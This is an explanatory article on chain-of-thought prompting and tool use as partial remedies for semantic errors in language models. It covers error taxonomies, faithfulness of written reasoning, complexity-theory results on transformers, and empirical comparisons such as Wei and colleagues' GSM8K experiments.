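# Chain-of-thought prompting and tool use as partial remedies for semantic errors in language models

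## Semantic errors and the two remedies

A large language model usually answers questions fluently, whether or not the answer is right. It can misunderstand what a problem asks, overlook a condition or draw a conclusion that does not follow. Researchers commonly use two remedies for these semantic errors. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In tool use, the model passes part of the work to an ordinary program such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a logic solver. Neither eliminates these errors completely, and how much each one helps depends on the kind of error.

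### What counts as a semantic error

A semantic error is a well-formed output that gets the meaning wrong. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, has separate labels for three kinds of these errors. "Prompt misinterpretation" is misconstruing the question or the quantities in it. A "constraint error" is failing to enforce a condition or to reject a solution that violates one. A "reasoning error" is an invalid step, an unsupported inference or a missing case.

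Misreading is the narrower term, for cases where the model misunderstands a problem's facts or its question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the prompting method, gives an example in which Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones, and the model must find how many are gold. Google's model LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110, took the result, 80, to be the number of silver coins, subtracted that from 110 and answered 30. Both subtractions are correct but irrelevant to the question, whose answer is 70.

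Three other kinds of failure can be mistaken for semantic errors. A syntax error is a fault of form, such as an unclosed bracket in a program. It shows up when someone tries to run the code, whereas a program with a semantic error runs but returns the wrong number. An arithmetic slip is a wrong result from the right calculation. Asked about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, LaMDA wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, when the product is 600. A model may also lack a fact it needs. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which adapts a scheme for students' mistakes, distinguishes a slip in an otherwise correct solution from a "knowledge gap", which is a missing definition, term or formula. Someone who doesn't know the formula for the volume of a cone can understand a cone problem and still be unable to solve it.

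Real errors do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. In another of Wei and colleagues' problems, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. A mid-sized version of Google's PaLM model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, but the correct answer is 8. Wei and colleagues classified this as an error of semantic understanding. That label seems fair, though another grader might have chosen differently, because a missing fact (12 inches to the foot) could explain part of the error but not why the model multiplied instead of dividing.

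### The three error types

Much of the literature sorts wrong answers into misreadings, calculation errors and missing steps. The scheme goes back to Wei and colleagues, who read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and classified them by how much editing each needed to become correct. Some needed only a calculator. Others needed one more step. In one problem, Kelian has a recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. The model worked out that the second has 40, but gave 40 as the total without adding the first 20. Slightly more than half of the solutions needed substantial rewriting, and nearly all of those involved a misunderstanding. A fourth class, "symbol mapping", covered solutions that were sound except for a wrong number in one equation.

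Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, reduced this to three classes: calculation errors, missing-step errors and semantic misunderstanding errors. The last class includes incoherent steps as well as misreading. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, kept the three names but used GPT-3.5 for most of the sorting. They instructed it to count a lack of common sense as misunderstanding and "hallucination" (invented content) as a missing-step error. When they checked a sample by hand, the overall pattern held, though on GSM8K the number of calculation errors fell from the 18 counted by GPT-3.5 to 6. Counts from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, even where the names match.

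Other schemes group errors differently. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) classifies both missing steps and invalid inferences as "false rule", and misunderstood units as "false premise". In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) examined 583 problems from the harder MATH benchmark that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had got wrong, and identified 21 classes of error. They have separate classes for ignoring a stated condition, adding one that the problem does not contain, and misinterpreting one. Another class, "incorrect logical implication", covers cases where the model starts from a true statement and draws a conclusion that does not follow from it.

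The extra detail matters here because the three older categories do not separately cover answers that ignore a condition or inferences that fail even though the model understood the question, so two more terms are needed for these failures.

### Meeting the conditions, and following from them

Constraint satisfaction means finding an answer that meets every stated condition at once. A small puzzle is enough to show it. Ana, Ben and Cleo take seats 1 to 3, with seat 1 on the left. There are three clues:

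1. Ana is not in seat 1.
2. Ben sits to the left of Cleo.
3. If Ben is in seat 1, Ana is in seat 3.

Three people can fill three seats in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Clue 1 rules out two of them, clue 2 another two, and clue 3 one more.

| Seats 1, 2, 3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | Out by clue 1: Ana is in seat 1 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | Out by clue 1: Ana is in seat 1 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | Out by clue 2: Ben is to the right of Cleo |
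| Cleo, Ben, Ana | Out by clue 2: Ben is to the right of Cleo |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | Out by clue 3: Ben is in seat 1, but Ana is in seat 2 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | Meets all three clues |

A model that answers "Ben, Ana, Cleo" has broken a condition, which anyone can confirm by checking the answer against clue 3. Misreading a clue is harder to catch because the answer can still be correct. If a model takes "to the left of" to mean "directly to the left of", clue 2 eliminates "Ben, Ana, Cleo" as well, and the model reaches the correct order by solving a different puzzle from the one it was given.

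An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are actually true. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The conclusion is false, but the error is in the first premise. By contrast, "All dogs are mammals; all poodles are mammals; therefore all poodles are dogs" is invalid, even though every statement in it is true. If "cats" replaces "poodles", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false.

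The puzzle illustrates both notions. "Ana is in seat 3" follows validly from the clues because every order that satisfies them puts her there. If a model used only clues 1 and 2, which leave two possible orders, and concluded "so it must be Ben, Cleo, Ana", its answer would satisfy every clue but its argument would be invalid. Another tempting mistake is to reverse clue 3 and argue that Ben must be in seat 1 because Ana is in seat 3. Ben is in seat 1 in the solution, but clue 3 does not establish this, since "Cleo, Ben, Ana" also satisfies it.

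Wei and colleagues found a mild case of faulty reasoning among the solutions that LaMDA got right. Of 36 sunbathing penguins, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave to eat. The model computed 12 swimmers, then 12 diners, and answered 12 without subtracting either group from 36. The number left on the snow is also 12, so a grader who looks only at the final answer marks the solution correct. Wei and colleagues found such coincidences rare when the model has to supply a number, and far more likely in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Final-answer scores can therefore measure constraint satisfaction fairly directly, but they are weak evidence of validity unless someone also reads the steps.

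### How written steps and tools work

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything before it:

P(next token | the prompt and all the text so far)

The software picks a token (the most probable one, in the experiments described here), adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Nothing in this loop compares the output with the conditions of the problem. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on checking blockchain programs, concludes that such models "do not reason in the human sense". Wei and colleagues leave that question open, and the measurements do not depend on the answer. It does matter that each added token becomes input for the next.

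When a model answers directly, it writes no intermediate steps. In the seating puzzle, it would have to produce "Ben" as the first name without writing out the elimination. With a chain of thought, the model writes the elimination first. After the text "Ana is not in seat 1, and neither is Cleo, because Ben is to her left, so seat 1 holds", the next word, "Ben", is easy to predict.

Two standard prompting methods get a model to produce a chain of thought, and neither requires retraining. The few-shot method of Wei and colleagues puts worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only "The answer is 11". The chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans make six balls and that five plus six is eleven. The model then tends to imitate this pattern on the new question. Wei and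 colleagues wrote eight such examples and used the same eight for most of their arithmetic tests.

The zero-shot method uses no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave it a second prompt, which they call "self-augmented", containing the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number.

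Since late 2024, much of the work of eliciting a chain of thought has moved from prompting to training. Developers trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one. On mathematics problems, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right, so an invalid step isn't penalized if the answer is still correct.

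Tool use adds a step to the token loop. The model writes a call, such as a line of Python or a sum for a calculator. The surrounding software runs it and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there and may make another call. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler, earlier version in which a Python program recomputed every equation in a finished chain and carried the results forward into later equations. This fixes the rose bush problem but not the one about Gretchen's coins, where the equations were already correct but the model had misread the problem.

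In another of their examples, Mike scores 4 points at ping pong in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Prompted to write only an equation, LaMDA produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which applies the percentage to the minutes instead of the points. The expression actually equals 9, which happens to be the right answer (4 points plus 5). A calculator would therefore have corrected the answer but not the misreading.

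Stronger tools, such as solvers, have the same problem one stage earlier. A solver is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether formal statements can all be true together, or whether one follows from others. It could easily solve the seating puzzle, but someone must first translate the clues from English into code or logic, a step called formalization. If the model does this and misreads a clue, the solver receives the wrong constraint.

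### Faithful and post-hoc reasoning

A chain of thought can contain no errors and still have had nothing to do with the answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and post-hoc if it justifies an answer already settled by other means. Later work relies on a distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual process) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not describe how the program reached it.

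Here is a chain of thought for the seating puzzle: "Ana is not in seat 1. Cleo is not in seat 1 either, because Ben sits to her left. So Ben is in seat 1. By clue 3, Ana is in seat 3, which leaves seat 2 for Cleo." Every step is valid and the answer is correct. Two models could write this same text but reach the answer differently. One uses each step to work out the next and gets the final order from them, so its chain is faithful. The other was trained on this puzzle and its solution, and had already computed the answer "Ben, Cleo, Ana" before writing the first word of the explanation, so its chain is post-hoc. Readers can't tell which chain is faithful from the text alone, because both models wrote the same words.

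"Post-hoc" is a slightly misleading name because it suggests that the answer comes first on the page, when in the second model it comes last. A faithful chain can also be wrong, as LaMDA's was if its muddled subtractions really led it to the answer of 30 gold coins.

Some studies nevertheless label reasoning by how it looks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the label "post-hoc rationalization" for a response that "appears to give the answer first, then make up reasoning". This label may well catch clumsy cases, but it would not apply to the second model's chain. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model works would not need the explanation. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights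 random words of the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides.

To tell whether a model works from the clues or from memory, an experimenter has to change the puzzle and see whether the answer changes. Changing clue 3 to "if Ben is in seat 1, Ana is in seat 2", for example, makes the solution "Ben, Ana, Cleo". A model that works from the clues should change its answer, while one that relies on memory may well repeat the old order with a new explanation to match. Even a clear result would apply only to that model on that sort of puzzle. Jacovi and Goldberg thought perfect faithfulness would probably never be found, and proposed measuring it by degree, for particular models, tasks and even single inputs.

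## What theory says about written steps and tools

Writing a chain of thought gives a model more computation before it answers, whether or not the chain is faithful. Since 2023, theorists have proved results about how much computation this adds and which problems a model cannot solve without it. These results concern idealized models, and many rest on unproven assumptions that most specialists believe.

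### One pass through the layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through these layers in order. Each layer works on every position in the text at once and can combine information from different positions. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A model with 80 layers takes 80 sequential steps per token, whether the prompt is ten words long or ten thousand.

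To answer a two-hop question like "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" directly, a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then his mother in the same pass. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University traced such questions through the layers. The models easily identified Stevie Wonder, but they went wrong on the second hop when his name was slow to move up through the layers. More layers made a correct answer more likely, but larger models still tended to use the first half of their layers on a single fact.

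If the model first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the name becomes part of its input. On the next pass, the name is available from the first layer, so the model can use every layer to find his mother. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved a general version of this for an idealized transformer. Given a list in which each entry points to another, such a transformer can follow k links by writing k tokens, however long the list is.

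### Which problems need written steps

Theorists state these results in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Problems for circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates |
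| TC⁰ | The same, with extra gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Problems for polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, where the number of layers grows with log n |
| L | Problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| NL | The same, for a computer that may guess and needs only one lucky run to reach a "yes" |
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
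| P/poly | Problems for polynomial-size circuits, with a different circuit allowed for each input length |
| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |

Each class from AC⁰ to P contains the one before it, and P/poly and NP both contain P. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that P is smaller than NP, but no one has proved either claim.

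A transformer that answers directly resembles a circuit with a fixed number of layers. The review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place such models inside TC⁰. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to two school tasks, evaluating an expression such as (7 × 5) ÷ (6 − 1) and solving a system of linear equations. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every number fits in one token, and assumes that the network's numerical precision grows only with log n. Both tasks are at least as hard as anything in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, at some problem size no such transformer gets every answer right.

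A small transformer can solve arithmetic problems and equations of any length if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer for arithmetic and a four-layer one for equations. Both have fixed width and write the derivation one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues also covered dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and reuses their answers. Dynamic programming is the usual way to find the fewest edits that turn one string into another.

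How much a chain adds depends on its length. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens first, the main result of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do by writing t(n) tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. The transformer uses these records to work out what is in the machine's memory as it writes later tokens. The right half means that a computer with memory proportional to t(n) + log n can do anything a transformer can do by writing t(n) tokens.

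Three lengths matter most:

- **Logarithmic.** The model stays within L. If L and NL differ, it still cannot tell whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a chain this short would help.
- **Linear.** The model can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. One example is tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles.
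- **Polynomial.** The model can solve exactly the problems in P.

The positive results require some changes to the standard architecture. Attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions) gives equal weight to the positions it selects and no weight to the rest. A position can't attend to itself, and the network uses a modified normalization step. The upper limits hold with or without these changes, so they are more secure than the positive results.

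In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume fixed-precision numbers, which are closer to real hardware. Under that assumption, a model that answers directly can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. A chain of T tokens can simulate any circuit of T gates, with each token giving the output of one gate, so chains of polynomial length can solve every problem in P/poly. However, this result allows a different network for each input length, whereas a developer trains one network for all lengths.

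Li and colleagues also explained why very short chains add so little. If each token can take two values, a chain of log₂ n tokens has only n possible versions. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so it needs no extra serial steps.

They then trained small transformers on the shuffling problem and three others. Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffling problem mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Training on written steps also gives a model more to learn from, so as a control they trained some models to predict the intermediate results without feeding those results back in. On the three tasks thought to need serial computation, models that wrote out the steps always did better, especially when they had few layers. This is good evidence that the extra computation matters, at least in models of this size.

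### How long the chain has to be

Other theorists have studied how short a chain can be and still work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers models in which each attention head attends to a single position. These models need a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input's length to multiply numbers, find a median or decide whether a string has an odd number of ones. Known methods use chains close to these minimum lengths.

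Tomlinson and colleagues instead limited how much information the model can use while producing one token. Wherever the text is divided in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can pass from the first part to the second. They proved that, under this limit, three tasks need chains whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and finding a path through a network. If a chain is too short, they can construct two inputs with different answers that the model cannot tell apart at any step. The model writes the same chain for both, so it gets one wrong.

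In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, deciding whether a count is odd or even requires no chain of thought, while in the hard-attention model it requires one that grows linearly with the input. The minimum length therefore depends on the idealized model as well as the problem, and neither result should be treated as a measurement of a real system.

Real systems show a similar pattern. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 500 examples of each task at each of six sizes, up to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in line with the input size. When they switched off the internal reasoning and asked for visible steps in 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of its accuracy on the triplet and path problems, but 200 words were enough to recover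 the rest. The model's internal reasoning was often much longer than 200 words, so the growth in tokens doesn't show how many it needed.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports a threshold on ordinary benchmark questions too. Across 31 prompts that asked for chains of different styles and lengths, a model generally got a question right only if its response exceeded a certain length. For one question, a threshold of about 53 tokens correctly predicted whether the model got the answer right for all but two of the prompts.

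### Searching for an answer that meets every condition

Checking a proposed answer to a constraint problem takes one pass through the conditions, but finding an answer can be much harder. The seating puzzle with Ana, Ben and Cleo had 6 possible orders, while ten people can sit in about 3.6 million orders and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A good solver doesn't try them all. A few deductions solved the three-person puzzle, and deduction also solves many larger ones. Solving gets hard when the deductions run out and the solver has to guess, work out the consequences and backtrack.

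Constraint satisfaction is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and all known methods take exponential time on the worst cases. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer using roughly n² operations per token. If polynomially long chains of thought could solve every constraint problem, that simulation would solve them in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So unless P equals NP, some problems need chains longer than any polynomial. This result covers only the worst cases as problems grow, and finding where a particular model starts to fail requires experiments with puzzles.

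Logical validity has the same difficulty. To confirm that a conclusion follows, one has to rule out every case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and 30 independent true-or-false statements already have over a billion combinations. Rules of the form "if A and B, then C" are an exception because a reasoner can apply them one after another, and they provide the clearest theoretical case for written steps. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, reasoning with such rules is among the hardest problems in P. A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough, but under the usual assumptions, direct answering and chains of logarithmic length are not.

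### Errors along a long chain

Long chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 61% for 50 steps, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. Merrill and Sabharwal cite some evidence from Dziri and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 did worse on problems with deeper computations. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a later model by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy first rises with chain length and then falls as errors build up.

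The arithmetic is correct, but the independence assumption is doubtful. If a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten and gets 90% of steps right on the tenth, it averages 99% per step but completes a 100-step chain on about 90% of problems, rather than the 37% that independence would predict. The per-step rate can also be far better than 99%. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers that were almost perfect on chains of about 500 tokens. If errors were independent, getting 99% of such chains entirely right would require an error rate of no more than about one token in 50,000.

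A model can also repair its mistakes. If checking catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to about 90%. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a one-layer model that sees only the previous result with one that also sees the original input. Even without explicit checking, an intermediate error does less harm to the second model's answer because that model relies less on the intermediate result. The task was a two-step regression, though, which is very different from noticing a misread clue.

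An outside checker can do more. Communications of the ACM gives the example of Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean. A Lean program checks each proof, and the system tries again until one passes. If the checker is reliable and the attempts are independent, a system with a 37% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Constraint problems suit this approach because checking a solution takes little computation, provided that the checker has the right constraints.

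### Tools and the token budget

A program can carry out steps that the model would otherwise have to write. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) gave a two-part formal argument that such tools help. The first part uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns an unpredictable m-bit string for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. A model that can call the oracle is certain to get the string, whereas a text-only model has to guess it and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This proves that tools can make some correct outputs far more likely, but it relies on a function that nobody can compute without the tool, whereas a logic puzzle or a sum can be worked out without one.

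The second part is more useful because it allows the text-only model to work through the same algorithm by hand. Lin and Xu count a strategy as feasible for model M on problem x, within a budget of B tokens, if there is some text y that carries it out with

M(y | x) > 0 and cost(y) ≤ B

The token count includes the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool. Code for a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but writing out the checks takes at least ten million steps. For any token limit, some problems are large enough that the written steps no longer fit but the code still does. The tool-using model can also do everything the text-only model can by not using the tool, so it has strictly more feasible strategies.

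The argument depends on the program staying short as the problem grows, and on the data not using up the budget. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which Python can solve in one line. But its table of coefficients has a million entries, which count towards the budget if they are in the prompt. The program does save space when the data are in a file or can be generated from a short rule.

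When a model moves a search into code, the program still has to do the search. A program that tested a billion seating orders a second would need about 77 years to try every order of twenty people, although a solver that discards partial seatings as soon as they break a clue can often finish much sooner. The condition M(y | x) > 0 requires only that the model has some chance of writing the right program, so the theorem gives no reason to expect fewer misread clues.

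Lin and Xu tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 512 hard competition problems. The model had 256 attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt counted as a success. This measure suits a theorem about what is possible but is a weak test of reliability. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only with a Python interpreter and 1.8% only without one. The version with the interpreter was also about 9% ahead on the problems that seemed least suited to standard algorithms. In this comparison, Lin and Xu describe only that version as trained by reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may come from the training.

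### What the theorems leave open

Showing that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will produce one that does. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this limit of their own positive results. Feng and colleagues' small models did learn their tasks, and one trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 18. But each model had a million training examples, with correct steps written out in a fixed format. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, often failed to use a method it had been given when its internal reasoning was off. It refused to count 1s one at a time, or jumped straight to a wrong total.

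The theorems also don't show whether the written steps mean what they appear to mean. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought mainly leads a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. Theorems about hand-built models can't settle this hypothesis about trained ones. The extra serial steps also don't have to involve words. Looped transformers, for example, run the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations.

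The theorems have one implication for faithfulness. If a model reliably solves a problem that is too hard for a single pass, and it hasn't memorized the answer, it can't have worked out the answer before it started writing, so the chain is unlikely to be entirely post-hoc. But the theorems don't give the size at which a problem becomes too hard for a particular model, and they don't require the tokens to have their ordinary meanings. The proofs would still hold if a model used "seat 2" as a code for "Ana is not in seat 1".

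## Comparisons of the same model with and without written steps

The simplest way to find out whether written steps help is to test one model twice on the same questions, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt to write a chain of thought first. The difference in score is the effect of the prompt on accuracy, but it does not show why the score changes. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the output longer, puts intermediate results into the text and may include worked solutions. Any of these could matter, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one does.

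### The 2022 experiments

Wei and colleagues ran the comparison with few-shot prompts on five sets of math word problems, using several sizes of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM and two other models. The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Written steps raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained specifically on such problems.

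Small models got no such benefit. These are the GSM8K scores, with Wei and colleagues' estimates for the sizes of GPT-3:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
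| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Most models under about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy when they wrote out steps. They wrote fluent but illogical chains, or repeated themselves and never reached a final answer. They already scored near zero on GSM8K, so the loss is easier to see on one-step problems, where the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 13.5% to 3.9%. Ten billion isn't a fixed threshold, though, and training evidently matters as well as size. Zhong and colleagues later got 35.1% on GSM8K from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with a step-by-step prompt, more than double the score of LaMDA, a model ten times the size.

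The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest LaMDA improved from 7.6% to 44.9% on a set of multi-step problems called MultiArith, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on one-step problems. The largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on the one-step problems. This roughly fits the theory, since a model that can solve a problem in one pass doesn't need extra passes. But a model that already scores 90% also has little room to improve, and we can't separate the two explanations from these figures.

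### Which part of the prompt does the work

To find out why the prompt helped, Wei and colleagues tried three altered versions of it on the largest LaMDA and PaLM models. In one version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This should have worked as well as a full chain of thought if the only benefit of the chain were producing the right equation. It helped on problems with one or two steps but made little difference on GSM8K, where the hard part is getting from the story to the equation.

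Another version replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. This gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no meaningful text, and it scored about the same as when it answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. That conclusion is a little too broad, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so no intermediate result gets back into the text. In the terms of the theory, the dots add parallel work but no sequential steps. The row of dots was also probably much shorter than a full chain of thought. The experiment does rule out the idea that any extra tokens would produce the gain, at least for models not trained to use them.

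In the last version, the examples gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Accuracy again stayed close to the level of direct answering, so the steps have to come before the answer to help. If worked solutions helped only by reminding a model of relevant things it learned in training, their position shouldn't matter. The result is also decent evidence that the answer depends on the written text when a model gets a question right only with a chain of thought. The chain could still be post-hoc on questions that the model gets right either way.

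The exact wording of the examples mattered less on arithmetic than on some other tasks. Three of the researchers independently wrote reasoning for the same arithmetic examples, and all three versions beat direct answering by a wide margin. In another task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. The largest LaMDA scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's, against 50% for direct answering. Two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A chain-of-thought prompt may therefore fail only because it was poorly written.

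Chain-of-thought prompting does not require worked examples. Wang and colleagues tested Kojima and colleagues' sentence, "Let's think step by step", on a later version of GPT-3. With this sentence and no examples, the model scored 56.4% on GSM8K, compared with 58.4% with Wei and colleagues' eight handwritten examples.

Wei and several of the same co-authors also introduced self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains, choosing tokens with some randomness, and the most common final answer is selected. Wang and colleagues found that using ten chains per problem raised the 56.4% to 70.7%. Voting works well against errors that differ from one chain to the next, such as a slip in multiplication, but it doesn't help when the model consistently misunderstands the problem. If seven of the ten chains misread the question and give the same wrong answer, the vote selects that answer.

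### Which tasks benefit

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that a chain of thought helps with almost any reasoning task. They went through 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gains were 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

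Sprague and colleagues did not count that last difference as a success for chain of thought, because the longer answers also use more computation. A fair comparison would let the direct-answering model use the same amount, for example by combining its answers to several prompts. The same objection applies to the large gains in mathematics, although a few extra direct answers probably could not match them.

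Researchers prefer to publish methods that work, which can bias a survey of published results. Sprague and colleagues therefore also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found much the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the harder MATH benchmark. Questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Giving the models worked examples, rather than just an instruction to reason, barely changed which tasks benefited.

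How much written steps help depends on whether the problem has what Sprague and colleagues call a natural and well agreed formal system.Solving 12 × 4 uses one, but a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day has none, even though answering it takes some thought (a waterfall would do). Many tasks fall somewhere in between. In one set of murder mysteries, the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. That is a clear logical rule, but working out from the story who had a motive takes common sense. Written steps gave models moderate gains on these mysteries.

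The same split appears within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought. On the rest, models did almost as well answering directly as they did with chain of thought.

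The equals sign is a rough marker of mathematical problems. It could appear in the model's response as well as in the question, so the grouping depends partly on how the model approached the problem. Some exceptions outside mathematics also make more sense given the format of the questions. For example, MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions contain no mathematics but still benefit from written steps. Each one requires the model to judge two separate situations and pick the option with the right combination of judgements, so it has to keep track of two results.

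Results for legal questions are mixed. In the survey, a dataset of legal arguments in civil procedure showed one of the ten largest gains from written steps outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. But in Sprague and colleagues' own tests, written steps made little or no difference on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. A legal argument can have many steps, as when a court must decide whether each element of a rule applies, but if each step is a judgement about what a phrase means, writing the steps down may not improve the judgements. Two datasets are too few to show whether written steps help with legal questions in general.

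### Planning a solution and carrying it out

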